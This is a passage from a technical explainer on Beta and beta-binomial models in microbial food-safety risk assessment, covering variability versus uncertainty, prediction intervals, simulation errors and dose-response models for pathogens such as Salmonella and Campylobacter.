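| Same | 20 | 2.35 | 4.00 | 63% |
| Same | 1,000 | 117.5 | 10,000 | 99% |
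| Beta(3, 49) | 1,000 | 53 | 1,026 | 95% |

The assessor knows the rate equally well in the first three rows, yet the share runs from 8% to 99%, because chance partly cancels out over many trials while an error in the rate affects every trial in the same direction. For the chicken plant's next 1,000 packs, chance shifts the percentage of packs contaminated by about 0.7 points (one standard deviation), and uncertainty about the rate shifts it by 3.2. For 10,000 packs, the effect of chance falls to 0.2 points, while the effect of uncertainty about the rate stays at 3.2.

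A claim that a plant's contamination is "95% uncertainty" therefore makes no sense without the number of packs. The two parts of the variance are equal when N = a + b, which is 52 packs for this plant. Most of the variance comes from chance below that number and from the unknown rate above it.

More data lower the share of the variance that comes from the unknown rate, but forecasting for enough packs raises it again. If the laboratory had found 200 positives in 5,000 packs, the posterior from a flat prior would be Beta(201, 4801). The unknown rate would then account for 17% of the variance in the number of positives among the next 1,000 packs, but 99.5% among the next million. It can therefore account for nearly all the variance in a forecast for a country's annual consumption, even when the survey looks excellent.

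The percentages apply to variances, not standard deviations. In the Council's 20-year example, the two parts have standard deviations of 1.5 and 2.0, which add up to 3.5, but the total standard deviation is 2.5. A chart that stacks standard deviations therefore overstates the total.

Insurers use the same fraction to set premiums, weighing a customer's own claims against the average for similar customers. OpenActTexts' *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory*, a chapter of an open actuarial textbook, gives the customer's own record of n periods a weight of n/(n + K). K is the variance due to chance in one period divided by the variance between customers' true averages. When outcomes are yes-or-no and the probability of a yes follows a Beta distribution across customers, K equals a + b and the weighted estimate equals the Bayesian posterior mean.

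In the Council's example, a 20-year record would therefore get 63% of the weight in a revised estimate of the rate. Uncertainty about the rate also accounts for 63% of the variance in a 20-year forecast. The two figures match because a count is informative about the rate only to the extent that its variation comes from differences in the rate rather than from chance.

### Why a single forecast does not reveal the split

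For one trial, the beta-binomial probability of success is a/(a + b), so it depends only on the Beta's mean. An assessor with Beta(3, 49), one with Beta(30, 490) and one who is certain that the rate is 5.8% all give the next pack a 5.8% chance of being contaminated. The variance of the outcome is also the same for all three, and the forecast doesn't show that they divide it differently between variability and uncertainty.

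*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) gives an extreme case with two forecasters and a coin. The first is sure that the coin lands heads two-thirds of the time. The second thinks it always lands the same way, with a two-thirds probability that this is heads. Both give a one-third chance of tails on the next toss. By the law of total variance, all the spread in the first forecaster's prediction comes from chance, and all the spread in the second's comes from lack of knowledge. Their forecasts differ once they cover several tosses together. The first forecaster gives a 1 in 243 chance of five tails in a row, while the second still gives 1 in 3.

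Checking single forecasts against outcomes can't separate these two beliefs either. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that gives a 50% chance, based on an X-ray, that a patient needs a cast. The scans that receive this forecast might all be ambiguous, or half might clearly call for a cast and half clearly not, with the model unable to tell them apart. If one doctor judges each scan, half the verdicts are "cast" in both cases. If two doctors judge each scan independently, they disagree about half the time when the scans are ambiguous and never when the scans are clear.

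Two outcomes are enough to find the variance of the rate, because the probability that both are successes is the square of the mean rate plus that variance, as in Cook's example. But the method needs repeated outcomes at the same underlying rate, and Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that many health outcomes happen only once per patient.

The single-trial result also helps in deciding whether to use a Beta at all. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security assessed the risk of bioterrorism with an event tree, a diagram that branches at each stage of an attack and ends in scenarios, each with its own distribution of deaths. The department gave the branch probabilities Beta distributions based on experts' judgments. Washburn (2008), in *Review of BTRA Modeling*, an appendix to an earlier National Research Council report, pointed out that replacing every Beta with its mean would leave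 the distribution of deaths from an incident unchanged. The means are enough because each branch probability enters a scenario's probability only once, and the probabilities at different branching points are independent. Washburn recommended dropping the Betas, arguing that they added much complication and very little else.

Washburn's result applies to one incident, so it does not conflict with the Council's 2010 appendix, which calls the uncertainty about the threat critical and whose example covers 20 years. When the same unknown probability applies repeatedly, its mean is no longer enough. In the 2010 example, the chance of an event in both of the next two years is 3.25%, while squaring the mean gives 2.25%. Washburn's shortcut would fail in the same way for the total deaths from several attacks that share the same unknown branch probabilities.

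### An interval for the rate and an interval for the count

An assessor can report an interval for the rate or one for a future count, which is usually called a prediction interval. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* makes the same distinction for standard statistical methods, where a confidence interval concerns a model parameter and a prediction interval concerns an individual value.

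The textbook *Bayes Rules!* estimates a proportion and predicts a count in its chapter *Posterior Inference & Prediction*. Of 100 artists sampled from the collection of New York's Museum of Modern Art, 14 were born in 1965 or later. With a Beta(4, 6) prior, the posterior is Beta(18, 92), and the 95% interval for the share of such artists runs from 10% to 24%. Among the next 20 artists, the expected number born in 1965 or later is 3.3. The chapter gives 1 to 6 as an 80% prediction interval, but because counts are whole numbers, the probability that the count falls in that range is about 92%.

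The beta-binomial gives a 61% chance of 2, 3 or 4 artists among 20 people. Multiplying the 10% and 24% limits by 20 would wrongly suggest 95% confidence in a range of 2 to 4.8. The size of this error depends on N, as the chicken plant's interval of 1.2% to 13.5% shows.

| Packs predicted | Rate interval times packs | Chance that the count falls inside | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
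| 20 | 0.2 to 2.7 | 50% | 0 to 4 |
| 50 | 0.6 to 6.8 | 80% | 0 to 8 |
| 1,000 | 12 to 135 | 95% | 11 to 137 |

For 20 packs, scaling up the interval for the rate gives a range that excludes zero, the most probable count at 36%. Making the same mistake for 1,000 packs hardly matters, because chance contributes only 5% of the variance.

The opposite mistake is to report only the chance part of the spread. An assessor who treats the sample rate of 4% as the true rate will predict 28 to 52 contaminated packs in 1,000 and call this a 95% interval. Under Beta(3, 49), the count has only about a one-in-three chance of falling in that range. A large N makes this mistake worse, because nearly all the spread then comes from uncertainty about the true rate, which the assessor left out.

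The bioterrorism assessment confused the two kinds of spread in its main charts. The department drew 500 sets of branch probabilities, calculated the expected damage from each biological agent for each set, and plotted the spread of these averages. Washburn observed that the spreads would shrink to single points if the experts were certain of the probabilities, even though an attack's damage would remain highly unpredictable. The spreads were therefore too small for guarding against very damaging attacks, especially those using infectious diseases. By the same test, any published interval for a count leaves out chance if unlimited data would shrink it to a point.

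Experts make this mistake as well. In *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, Zhang, Heck and colleagues ran three randomized experiments with medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty. Participants saw the same findings with the uncertainty of the estimate, the spread of individual outcomes, or both. Those who saw only the uncertainty of the estimate could substantially overestimate how well a treatment works, while those who saw both judged more accurately. *How visualizing inferential uncertainty can mislead readers about treatment effects* (2020) reported two earlier experiments in which people were also willing to pay more for a treatment when they saw confidence intervals instead of prediction intervals.

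These studies concern outcomes for individuals, where chance usually causes most of the spread and a narrow interval for the average makes outcomes look more predictable than they are. For a total over thousands of servings, the interval for the rate is close to the right width, and the greater danger is treating the rate as known when forecasting.

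## Deciding what the Beta distribution stands for

"A Binomial count with a Beta-distributed rate" doesn't fully describe a model, because it leaves out how many items share each value of the rate. The forecast for the chicken plant assumed a single unknown rate for all 1,000 packs. The same two distributions can also describe a plant whose rate changes from batch to batch, or one where every pack has its own rate. The expected count is the same in all three cases, but the largest standard deviation is more than four times the smallest.

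### One formula, three situations

If the plant has one fixed rate that the assessor doesn't know, Beta(3, 49) describes uncertainty about that rate, and all 1,000 packs share the same rate.

The rate itself may also vary from batch to batch, perhaps because only some batches follow a thorough cleaning of the line. Beta(3, 49) then describes that variability, and the assessor could know the distribution exactly. Vose Software's *The number of successes in a certain number of trials*, a page of David Vose's online risk manual, uses a flock of sheep in winter as an example. A harsh winter lowers every sheep's chance of survival, so the chance varies from year to year but is the same for the whole flock. The number of survivors in a given winter is beta-binomial.

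Vose's manual also covers a probability that varies independently from trial to trial. In the chicken plant, each pack would have its own rate, unrelated to the rate of the pack beside it.

| What Beta(3, 49) describes | Rates drawn for 1,000 packs | Expected count | Standard deviation | Chance of more than 100 contaminated packs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the plant's one rate | 1 | 57.7 | 32.8 | About 1 in 10 |
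| Variation between ten batches of 100 packs | 10 | 57.7 | 12.5 | Less than 1 in 500 |
| Independent variation between packs | 1,000 | 57.7 | 7.4 | Less than 1 in 10 million |

All three standard deviations come from one formula. Two packs that share a rate are both contaminated with probability m² plus the variance of the rate, where m is the mean rate. Their covariance is therefore the variance of the rate, m(1 − m)/(a + b + 1). Dividing by m(1 − m), the variance for one pack, gives a correlation of 1/(a + b + 1), or 1/53 for this plant. If groups of n packs share a rate and the groups are independent, then

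variance of the count = N · m(1 − m) · [1 + (n − 1)/(a + b + 1)]

The term in square brackets is the earlier correction for clustered samples. Here N · m(1 − m) is 54.4. The correction multiplies it by 19.8 when all 1,000 packs share a rate, by 2.9 when packs share rates in groups of 100, and by 1 when each pack has its own rate.

If all 1,000 packs came from a single batch, the standard deviation would be 32.8 whether the Beta described uncertainty about a single shared rate or variation between batches. The standard deviations differ only when the forecast covers several batches, because good and bad batches partly offset one another, while a wrong estimate of a shared rate affects every batch. Over 100 batches of 100 packs, variation between batches and chance together give the percentage of contaminated packs a standard deviation of about 0.4 points, compared with 3.2 points for an unknown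 shared rate.

### Why a new rate for every pack adds no spread

Vose's manual gives the answer for independent rates, a Binomial with probability a/(a + b), and asks readers to work out why. The proof is short. Suppose pack i has its own rate pᵢ, drawn independently from a Beta distribution with mean m. Each pack's result depends only on its own rate, and the rates are independent, so the results are independent too. The probability of one particular sequence, with the first k packs contaminated and the rest clean, is the average of

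p₁ · p₂ · … · pₖ · (1 − pₖ₊₁) · … · (1 − p_N)

The average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages. Each of the first k factors averages m and each of the others averages 1 − m, which gives

mᵏ(1 − m)ᴺ⁻ᵏ

All C(N, k) sequences with k contaminated packs have the same probability, so the count is Binomial with rate m. If the packs shared one rate p, every factor would contain that same p, and the average of pᵏ(1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ would not split into a product of separate averages.

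The forecast depends only on the mean of the Beta distribution, not its width. Beta(3, 49) and Beta(30, 490) give the same forecast because both have a mean of about 5.8%. A process that gave each pack a rate of 100% with probability 5.8%, and a rate of zero otherwise, would also give the same forecast.

In the earlier example of two production lines, the variance was slightly below the Binomial's because exactly 500 packs came from each line. If each pack instead came from a line chosen at random, the variance would equal the Binomial's.

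Textbook descriptions of the beta-binomial often leave out the condition that trials must share a probability of success. JMP's *Beta-Binomial Distribution*, a teaching page from a statistics software company, recommends the distribution for counts that vary more than a Binomial allows, and says this can happen when the probability of success "varies from one trial to another". If the probability varies independently between trials, it can't produce the extra spread. One of the page's examples, defective items in lots whose defect rate differs at random, fits because the items in a lot share a rate. Another example is free throws by twenty basketball players of differing skill. If the players are selected at random and each throws once, the total is Binomial. If each throws ten times, the throws by one player share a rate and the total varies more than a Binomial allows.

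### The redrawing error

A modeller can accidentally turn uncertainty into independent variation. Suppose that for each of the plant's next 1,000 packs, a program draws a new rate from Beta(3, 49) and then uses it to draw whether the pack is contaminated. This is equivalent to simulating a Binomial with a known rate of 5.8%. The number of contaminated packs then has a standard deviation of 7.4, instead of the 32.8 it would have if the program drew one rate for all the packs. The size of the laboratory's sample also no longer affects the forecast, because a Beta based on a thousand times as many packs would give the same result if its mean were the same.

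The error can be partial in a spreadsheet. Vose Software's *Common spreadsheet mistakes in risk modeling* warns against entering the distribution of one uncertain quantity in several cells, because each cell then draws a different value in the same iteration and the model simulates an impossible scenario. Suppose one sheet of the chicken model covers 500 packs sold in shops and another covers 500 sold to restaurants. If each sheet draws its own rate from Beta(3, 49), the plant has two different rates at once, and the standard deviation of the total is 23.8 instead of 32.8.

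The remedy is to draw the rate once per iteration and have every cell that uses the rate refer to that draw. Two-dimensional Monte Carlo applies the same rule by drawing the uncertain rate in an outer loop and holding it fixed while the inner loop runs through the packs.

Applying one draw too widely is also a mistake. In Vose Software's example, a shop has 5,000 customers who spend an average of $20 each, with a standard deviation of $15. Multiplying a single random purchase by 5,000 treats all the customers as spending the same amount, which gives the total a standard deviation of $75,000 instead of the about $1,060 obtained by adding up 5,000 separate purchases. Drawing one batch's rate and applying it to a whole year's production is the same mistake in a food-safety model.

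Vose Software notes that errors of this type usually leave a simulation's average about right, so the common check of comparing that average with a hand calculation usually won't reveal them. A better check is to replace the Beta with a much narrower one that has the same mean. In a model that draws one shared rate for 1,000 packs, the spread of the count should then shrink sharply. If it barely changes, the model is probably drawing a new rate for each pack.

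### When the rate varies and the pattern of variation is unknown

Batches in real plants probably vary, and assessors rarely know exactly how much. A hierarchical model describes this variation and the uncertainty about it at separate levels. A Beta(a, b) describes how the rate varies between batches, and a second-order distribution describes uncertainty about a and b. In a simulation, the assessor draws a and b once per iteration, then a rate for each batch, and then a count for each batch.

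Suppose the plant's batch rates follow a Beta distribution with a + b = 52, and the assessor estimates their average at 5.8%, with the uncertainty in that estimate given by a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The variance of the count then has three parts.

| Forecast | Chance within batches | Variation between batches | Uncertainty about the average rate | Share from uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
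| 10 batches, 1,000 packs | 53 | 102 | 100 | 39% |
| 100 batches, 10,000 packs | 532 | 1,024 | 10,000 | 87% |

Testing more of the plant's past batches would reduce only the part due to uncertainty. As with packs, that part comes to dominate as the forecast covers more batches.

### Why one batch is not enough

If all 50 packs in the laboratory's sample came from one batch, 2 positives would be evidence about that batch's contamination rate but almost no evidence about how much the rate varies between batches. Every batch might have a rate near 4%. Or most batches might be clean and a few heavily contaminated, and the laboratory happened to test one in between.

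Fitting a beta-binomial to the single count does not help estimate how much the rate varies between batches. The beta-binomial probability of 2 positives is an average of Binomial probabilities over different rates, and an average can't exceed the largest value in it. The largest is the Binomial probability at a rate of exactly 4%, so the best-fitting model has no variation between batches. The same would be true of any other count, however much the rate really varies.

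Results from several batches contain the missing information. Suppose the laboratory tests 50 packs from each of ten batches and finds 20 positives in total. Here are two ways the positives might fall:

- 2, 1, 3, 2, 2, 4, 1, 2, 0, 3
- 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 9, 0, 0, 10, 0

If every batch had the same 4% rate, chance alone would give the counts a variance of 1.9. The variance in the upper row is 1.3, so there is no sign that those batches differ. The variance in the lower row is 15.8, about eight times what chance would produce. Solving the variance formula for a + b gives about 5.8, so the batch rates in the lower row roughly follow Beta(0.23, 5.6), where most rates are near zero and a few are very high.

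An assessor who ignored the batches would get the same posterior from both rows, Beta(21, 481), with a 95% interval from 2.6% to 6.1%. For the lower row, this interval describes no batch well, since the bad batches are near 20% and the rest are mostly near zero. It is also too narrow for the plant's long-run average, because 500 packs from such uneven batches give only as much information as about 60 independent packs.

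The fitted Beta can then be used as the prior for each batch. With Beta(0.23, 5.6), the estimated rate is 0.4% for a batch with no positives in 50 and 18% for a batch with 10. In the earlier example, giving each of ten factories its own flat prior added ten notional positives to data that contained none. A hierarchical model can avoid this by estimating the prior from all the factories together, without assuming that they have the same rate. But fixing a and b at their best-fitting values would leave out the uncertainty about them, which is large here because the evidence for serious variation comes from just two batches.

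Busschaert, Geeraerd and colleagues (2011) used a hierarchical Bayesian model to separate variability from uncertainty in data on microbial contamination of food. Such data are often censored, which means the laboratory knows only that a result lies above, below or between certain limits. They first fitted distributions to the censored data and compared the results with those from maximum likelihood and the bootstrap. They then extended the model to estimate a separate effect for each member of a group, such as each food company in national data or each place of origin in international data.

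The extension lets an assessor estimate the risk from one company's products instead of from an average product, and compare companies while allowing for uncertainty in the estimates. The assessor can also identify which characteristics help predict contamination, and attribute some of the apparently unexplained variability to differences between named companies, which a regulator can act on.

### What different sampling plans can reveal

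Testing many batches isn't always enough either. Ranta, Lindqvist and colleagues (2015), in *A Bayesian approach to the evaluation of risk-based microbiological criteria for Campylobacter*, combined two Swedish surveys of broiler chickens. One survey tested a single carcass from each of 617 batches and measured *Campylobacter* on 88 of them, or 14%. This result fits equally well if 14% of batches are contaminated throughout or if 28% are contaminated and half the carcasses in each carry the bacterium. When they analysed this survey alone, they had to assume that every carcass in a contaminated batch was contaminated.

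The other survey tested between 5 and 25 carcasses from each of 20 contaminated batches, and on average 98% were positive. Ranta and colleagues described the prevalence within contaminated batches by Beta(α, 2), with a best estimate for α of 85 and a 95% interval from 38 to 177. The Beta describes variability between batches, and the interval for α describes uncertainty. The average prevalence within a contaminated batch is 95% at the lower end of that interval and 98.9% at the upper end.

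The surveys also measured how many bacteria the contaminated carcasses carried. With the single-carcass survey alone, the share of the variance arising within batches was almost completely unknown (95% interval 0.15% to 100%). Adding the 20 batches narrowed the interval to 43–68%. These batches came from producers that had often delivered contaminated birds, so they may not represent contaminated batches in general. Ranta and colleagues also warn that the choice of prior for the variation between batches becomes critical when there are few batches.

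A Beta may not describe differences between batches well. For *Zero-inflated binomial regressions for modelling low prevalence of pathogens in chicken meat*, Hernández, Rodríguez-Lázaro and colleagues sampled 36 batches at a Spanish slaughterhouse and found *Salmonella* in 16 of 1,330 samples. They argue that a single Binomial rate would predict too few batches without any positives. They used a zero-inflated binomial model, which gives some samples a rate of zero and the rest a common rate above zero. Letting the rate above zero follow a Beta did not improve the model's fit.

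Their worked example shows how much the spread of contamination across batches matters for testing. In it, 80% of batches are clean and 25% of samples from the others are positive, so 5% of all samples are positive. Ten samples from a batch will all be negative 81% of the time, while a Binomial with a rate of 5% gives 60%. At that 5% rate, Hernández and colleagues calculate that about 58 samples would give a 95% chance of at least one positive. This is correct if the samples come from 58 different batches. If they all came from one batch, the chance would be only 20%, because 80% of batches are clean. If the batch is contaminated, about 10 samples are enough for a 95% chance of detecting it.

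### A Danish study that blurs the labels

In published assessments, the meaning of a Beta distribution may be unclear even when its formula is explicit. In *Exposure assessment of extended-spectrum beta-lactamases*, Carmo, Nielsen and colleagues (2014) estimated how much pork, beef and broiler chicken each contribute to Danish consumers' exposure to *E. coli* with enzymes that make the bacteria resistant to important antibiotics. In the methods section, they justify using Beta distributions by noting that earlier assessments used them to account for the "uncertainty and variability of estimates".

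The study uses Beta(s + 1, n − s + 1) distributions, where s is the number of positives in n samples from 2009 to 2011 combined. This is the posterior from a flat prior for one fixed rate, so it describes uncertainty alone. Yet the prevalence in Danish broiler meat rose from 3% in 2009 to 44% in 2011. Over the three years, 78 of 440 samples were positive, which gives a 95% interval of about 14% to 22%, far from both the 2009 and 2011 figures. For the most common resistance type, CMY-2, the published interval is 12.7% to 19.8%, although most of its increase came between 2010 and 2011.

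With ten times as many samples in each year and the same proportions positive, the interval for all types combined would narrow to about 17% to 19%, but the rise from 3% to 44% would remain. A Beta fitted to the differences between years would be a poor remedy, because three values that climb steeply look more like a trend than random draws. To forecast 2012, the assessor would need a model of the trend or at least a separate estimate for 2011.

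Pooling the years does less harm elsewhere in the study. Carmo and colleagues did it because pork and beef had few positives, and they also reported each meat's contribution year by year. They wanted the Betas mainly to show how common a resistance type could be if no sample had contained it. None of the 562 samples of Danish pork contained CTX-M-15, the dominant type in human infections, and the Beta gives an upper limit of 0.7% for its prevalence there. Using a Beta for uncertainty is reasonable here, provided the prevalence of this type was fairly stable over the three years.

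### Questions to ask of any Beta in a model

The assessor should be able to name the population by completing the sentence "this is the rate of contamination among…". If the answer is one plant's output over a stated period, the Beta probably describes uncertainty about a single rate. If the rates belong to many batches, plants or years, it describes variability between them. In dose-response models, the population may be people, with the Beta describing how the chance of infection differs between them. Parameters of the form s + 1 and n − s + 1 suggest a posterior for one rate, while parameters fitted to the results of many batches suggest variability. If the parameters come from an expert's mean and standard deviation, only the expert can say which was meant.

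The model's code or spreadsheet shows which items share a draw of the rate. For the chicken plant, the standard deviation ranges from 7.4 to 32.8 depending only on which items share a draw. The sharing should match a physical cause, such as one cleaning of the line for each batch, or one unknown rate for the whole plant.

If a Beta distribution describes uncertainty about a single rate for the whole plant, testing more packs will narrow it. If it describes variation between batches, testing more batches will establish its shape more exactly, but the curve may turn out wider than the assessor first thought. Testing packs from the batch about to leave the plant can instead reveal that batch's own rate, which is already fixed.

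## Modelling the chance of illness from a dose

In a dose-response model, the Beta distribution usually describes variability among people, some of whom resist a microbe that easily infects others. The distribution's parameters are uncertain because assessors have to estimate them from small experiments and outbreaks.

### One organism can be enough

Microbiologists traditionally assumed that a microbe is harmless below some minimal infective dose. FAO and WHO now reject this idea for microbes that infect the body, although toxins that bacteria have produced in the food can have a threshold.

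The usual alternative is the single-hit model. It assumes that a single organism can start an infection, and that each organism succeeds or fails independently of the others. If each has a probability p of succeeding, a person escapes one organism with probability 1 − p and all n organisms with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

risk of infection = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

This is the Binomial probability of at least one success, with organisms rather than packs as the trials. If each organism has a probability p = 5% of causing infection, a dose of ten organisms infects a person with probability 40%.

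### Hosts who differ in susceptibility

Now suppose that p varies between hosts according to Beta(a, b), and that all n organisms in one host face the same p. The average chance of escaping infection is then the beta-binomial probability of no successes. With k = 0 and n trials, the earlier formula gives B(a, b + n) / B(a, b), so the beta-binomial dose-response model is

average risk = 1 − B(a, b + n) / B(a, b)

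For a whole number of organisms, the ratio is a product of n simple fractions. With Beta(0.5, 9.5), which has a mean of 5%, and ten organisms, the product is

9.5/10 · 10.5/11 · 11.5/12 · … · 18.5/19 = 0.69

and the average risk is 0.31, compared with 0.40 if every host had the mean p of 0.05.

The average is lower because a host can be infected only once, so a higher p adds less to the risk of people whom ten organisms would probably infect anyway. Suppose half the hosts have a p of 10% and half are immune. The susceptible hosts' risk rises by 25 points, from 40% to 65%, but the immune hosts' risk falls by 40 points, to zero, so the average drops to 33%. Pérez-Reche (2024), in *Impact of heterogeneity on infection probability*, proves that the same holds for any Beta distribution of p between hosts.

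| Hosts, with a mean p of 5% in each case | 1 organism | 10 organisms | 100 organisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| All have p = 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| p follows Beta(0.5, 9.5) | 5% | 31% | 71% |
| 1 in 20 has p = 100%, the rest are immune | 5% | 5% | 5% |

A dose of one organism is a single trial, so the chance of infection depends only on the mean of p. At higher doses, variation in p between hosts flattens the dose-response curve, because the people who remain uninfected are increasingly the resistant ones.

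A simulation should draw a new p for each person and use it for all the organisms that person swallows. If 1,000 people each swallow ten organisms, the expected number of infections is 307, with a standard deviation of 15. Mistaking the Beta for uncertainty about a single p shared by everyone would give the same expected number but a standard deviation of 286. A person's p should also stay the same from one meal to the next, unless immunity changes it. For two meals with ten organisms each, keeping the same p gives an average risk of 44%, while drawing a new p for the second meal gives 52%.

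Risk assessors can also represent differences between hosts by giving each group its own fixed probability instead of using a Beta. For *Listeria*, FAO and WHO list one probability of illness per organism for healthy people and another, about 45 times higher, for susceptible people. They add that newer animal and outbreak data suggest much higher values.

### Differences between organisms

Organisms can also differ from one another. If each of the ten organisms has its own p, drawn independently from Beta(0.5, 9.5), the average risk goes back to 40%, just as a separate contamination rate for every pack left the Binomial unchanged. Pérez-Reche derives this result for any distribution of p.

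Schmidt, Pintar and colleagues (2013), in *Harnessing the Theoretical Foundations of the Exponential and Beta‐Poisson Dose‐Response Models*, likewise show that the Beta in these models cannot represent variation among individual pathogens. Yet the FAO and WHO guidance introduces the Beta for a p that varies "between organisms (e.g. different strains) or between hosts". This wording is defensible if each person swallows a single strain, because all the organisms in the dose then have the same p, but it is wrong for a dose that mixes many strains at random.

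### When only the average dose is known

An assessor rarely knows exactly how many organisms a person swallows. If the organisms lie scattered at random through a well-mixed food, the number in a portion follows a Poisson distribution, which depends only on the average number, d. The number of organisms that succeed in a host with probability p is then also Poisson, with mean pd, and the chance that none succeeds is e^(−pd). This gives the exponential model,

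risk of infection = 1 − e^(−pd)

Averaging over a Beta distribution of p gives the exact beta-Poisson model,

average risk = 1 − ₁F₁(a, a + b, −d)

where ₁F₁ is Kummer's confluent hypergeometric function, an infinite series that needs special software. Many assessors use an approximation instead:

average risk ≈ 1 − (1 + d/b)^(−a)

The approximation amounts to replacing the Beta with a Gamma distribution of shape a and rate b. A Gamma distribution has no upper limit, so it gives some hosts an infection probability above 1. The error is negligible when b is much larger than both 1 and a. One rule of thumb, for a between 0.02 and 2, is that b should exceed √(22a).

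Beta(0.5, 9.5) passes this test, since 9.5 is greater than √11, which is about 3.3. At an average dose of ten organisms, the exact risk is 30.0% and the approximate risk is 30.2%. Beta(0.5, 0.2) fails badly. At an average dose of 0.1 organisms, the approximation gives an infection risk of 18%, compared with 6.8% from the exact model. The 18% is impossible because only 9.5% of people swallow any organisms. FAO's 2003 guidelines on hazard characterization warn of this problem whenever a is greater than b. In the subtitle of *Comment on “Guidelines for Use of the Approximate Beta‐Poisson Dose–Response Model”* (2017), Schmidt complains that earlier published guidelines "continue to be ignored".

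The approximation shows how much variation between hosts can flatten the dose-response curve. Setting the risk to one half gives a median dose of b(2^(1/a) − 1). For *Salmonella*, FAO and WHO list a = 0.1324 and b = 51.43, so the median dose is about 9,600 organisms. If every host had the mean p of 0.26%, the median dose would be about 270.

### Counted doses and average doses

The choice between the beta-binomial and beta-Poisson models depends on what the assessor knows about the dose. FAO uses the beta-binomial when the dose is known exactly, as in a feeding trial in which researchers count the organisms. Researchers can do this with the parasite *Cryptosporidium parvum*. The beta-Poisson suits most trials with bacteria, in which volunteers drink a measured amount of a suspension and researchers know only the average number of organisms in that amount.

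An assessor can estimate a and b with one model and use them in the other. For example, an assessor can fit the beta-Poisson to a bacterial trial, then use the resulting a and b in a beta-binomial when a simulation of the food chain produces a whole number of organisms for each portion. Putting that number into the beta-Poisson would add the Poisson scatter a second time. The error is largest for small doses of a highly infectious microbe. A person who swallows exactly one organism with p near 100% will almost certainly become infected, but the beta-Poisson would give at most 63%, because 37% of people swallow no organisms when the average dose is one.

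Microbes in solid food often clump, which makes doses vary more than a Poisson distribution allows. With p fixed at 5% and an average dose of ten, the risk is 39% if doses follow a Poisson distribution. If clumping raises the variance of the dose from 10 to 110, the risk falls to 33% under a negative binomial distribution. FAO therefore advises assessors to use the whole distribution of doses, not just its mean, when the standard deviation is large relative to the mean.

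Clumping also affects the parameter estimates. In a norovirus study that FAO and WHO cite, the dose that infects half of those exposed was 1,015 genome copies for clumped virus and 18 for dispersed virus. An assessor who applies parameters from one form of the virus to the other could be badly wrong even with the right formula.

### Uncertainty about a and b

The fitted values of a and b only estimate how people differ. FAO's 2003 guidelines note that most data sets contain just a few dose groups with a few people in each. The volunteers are typically young and healthy, and they often take an antacid to help the microbe survive the stomach, so they may not represent the people who eat the food.

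Each volunteer's result also shows only whether that person was infected. If 31% become infected after swallowing ten organisms, p could vary between people according to Beta(0.5, 9.5), or it could be 3.6% for everyone. Giving another group 100 organisms would help to distinguish these explanations, because 71% would be expected to become infected under the first and 97% under the second. Researchers therefore infer differences between hosts from the shape of the curve across doses, and this inference depends on the single-hit assumptions.

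The data constrain a and b together, so assessors need a joint distribution for the pair. For *Salmonella*, FAO and WHO guidance gives separate 95% ranges of 0.0940 to 0.1817 for a and 43.75 to 56.39 for b. At low doses, the risk per organism is about a/b. This risk runs from 0.21% to 0.32% if the low end of a is paired with the low end of b and the high end with the high end, but from 0.17% to 0.42% if low ends are paired with high ends. The separate ranges do not show which combinations the data support. For *E. coli* O157, the same guidance lists a fixed a of 0.267 and a lognormal distribution for b, which leaves out both the uncertainty about a and any link between the two.

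The bootstrap is one way to obtain a joint distribution of a and b. The analyst simulates a new number of infections in each dose group, refits the model and repeats this many times, keeping a and b from each fit as a pair. A dose group with no infections will have none in any simulated trial, which is the same weakness described earlier for clean samples.

Schmidt and colleagues instead use Bayes' theorem to obtain a posterior for a and b. They break the beta-Poisson model into its component steps to avoid calculating Kummer's function. They draw pairs of a and b from the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method for sampling from distributions that have no convenient formula. Each pair defines a Beta distribution and therefore a dose-response curve. The spread of p within one Beta distribution represents variability between hosts, and the differences between the curves represent uncertainty.

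In their case study, an important part of the posterior existed only because the data contained no low doses. Many of the Betas there had extreme shapes of doubtful plausibility, and the usual approximation was especially poor for that part. For example, if about 60% of volunteers become infected at every dose of 1,000 organisms or more, a Beta in which 60% of hosts are almost certain to be infected by one organism and the rest are almost immune will fit well. Only data from volunteers given a few organisms could rule it out.

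The choice of parameters for sampling can also improve the estimation. *Dose-response relationship of Ralstonia solanacearum and potato*, a study of a plant disease, uses the mean a/(a + b), which corresponds to the hosts' average susceptibility, and the sum a + b, which corresponds to how alike they are, for this purpose. The study describes its sampled pairs of a and b as reflecting both "uncertainty and variability", which is accurate if each pair defines the variability and the spread between pairs is the uncertainty.

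Many assessments skip this step. *Risk Assessment of Foodborne Pathogens in Ready-to-Eat Poached Chicken in Shanghai, China* uses single values for *Salmonella* from an earlier study, a = 0.3126 and b = 2885. At low doses, these give a risk per organism about 24 times lower than the FAO and WHO values. The difference in outcome cannot explain this gap, because the Shanghai figure is for infection and the FAO and WHO curve is for illness, which should be no more common than infection. The gap is also far wider than the ranges FAO and WHO give for their own parameters, so a joint distribution fitted to one data set can still understate the uncertainty.

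The single-hit assumptions may be wrong. If bacteria help one another to infect a host, a model fitted to large doses will overstate the risk from small ones. In its 2003 guidelines, FAO judged the experiments up to then generally consistent with independent action. *Bacterial Cooperation Causes Systematic Errors in Pathogen Risk Assessment* (2015) challenges that view with two experiments on 2,073 insect larvae. The researchers fitted the exponential and beta-Poisson models only to doses that infected more than 20% of the larvae, as if they had no data on lower doses. The beta-Poisson fitted better in both experiments, but a good fit at high doses does not show that the extrapolation is right. Results from an insect pathogen are weak evidence about any particular human pathogen, although human trials have the same extrapolation problem.

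### Uncertainty and age in *Campylobacter* infection

The FAO and WHO parameters for *Campylobacter* include Beta distributions with two different meanings. Beta(0.21, 59.95) describes how susceptibility to infection varies between hosts. The guidance uses Beta(30, 61) for the probability of illness after infection, based on 89 infected people, of whom 29 became ill and 60 did not. Its parameters are each count plus 1, which indicates that this Beta describes uncertainty about a single rate.

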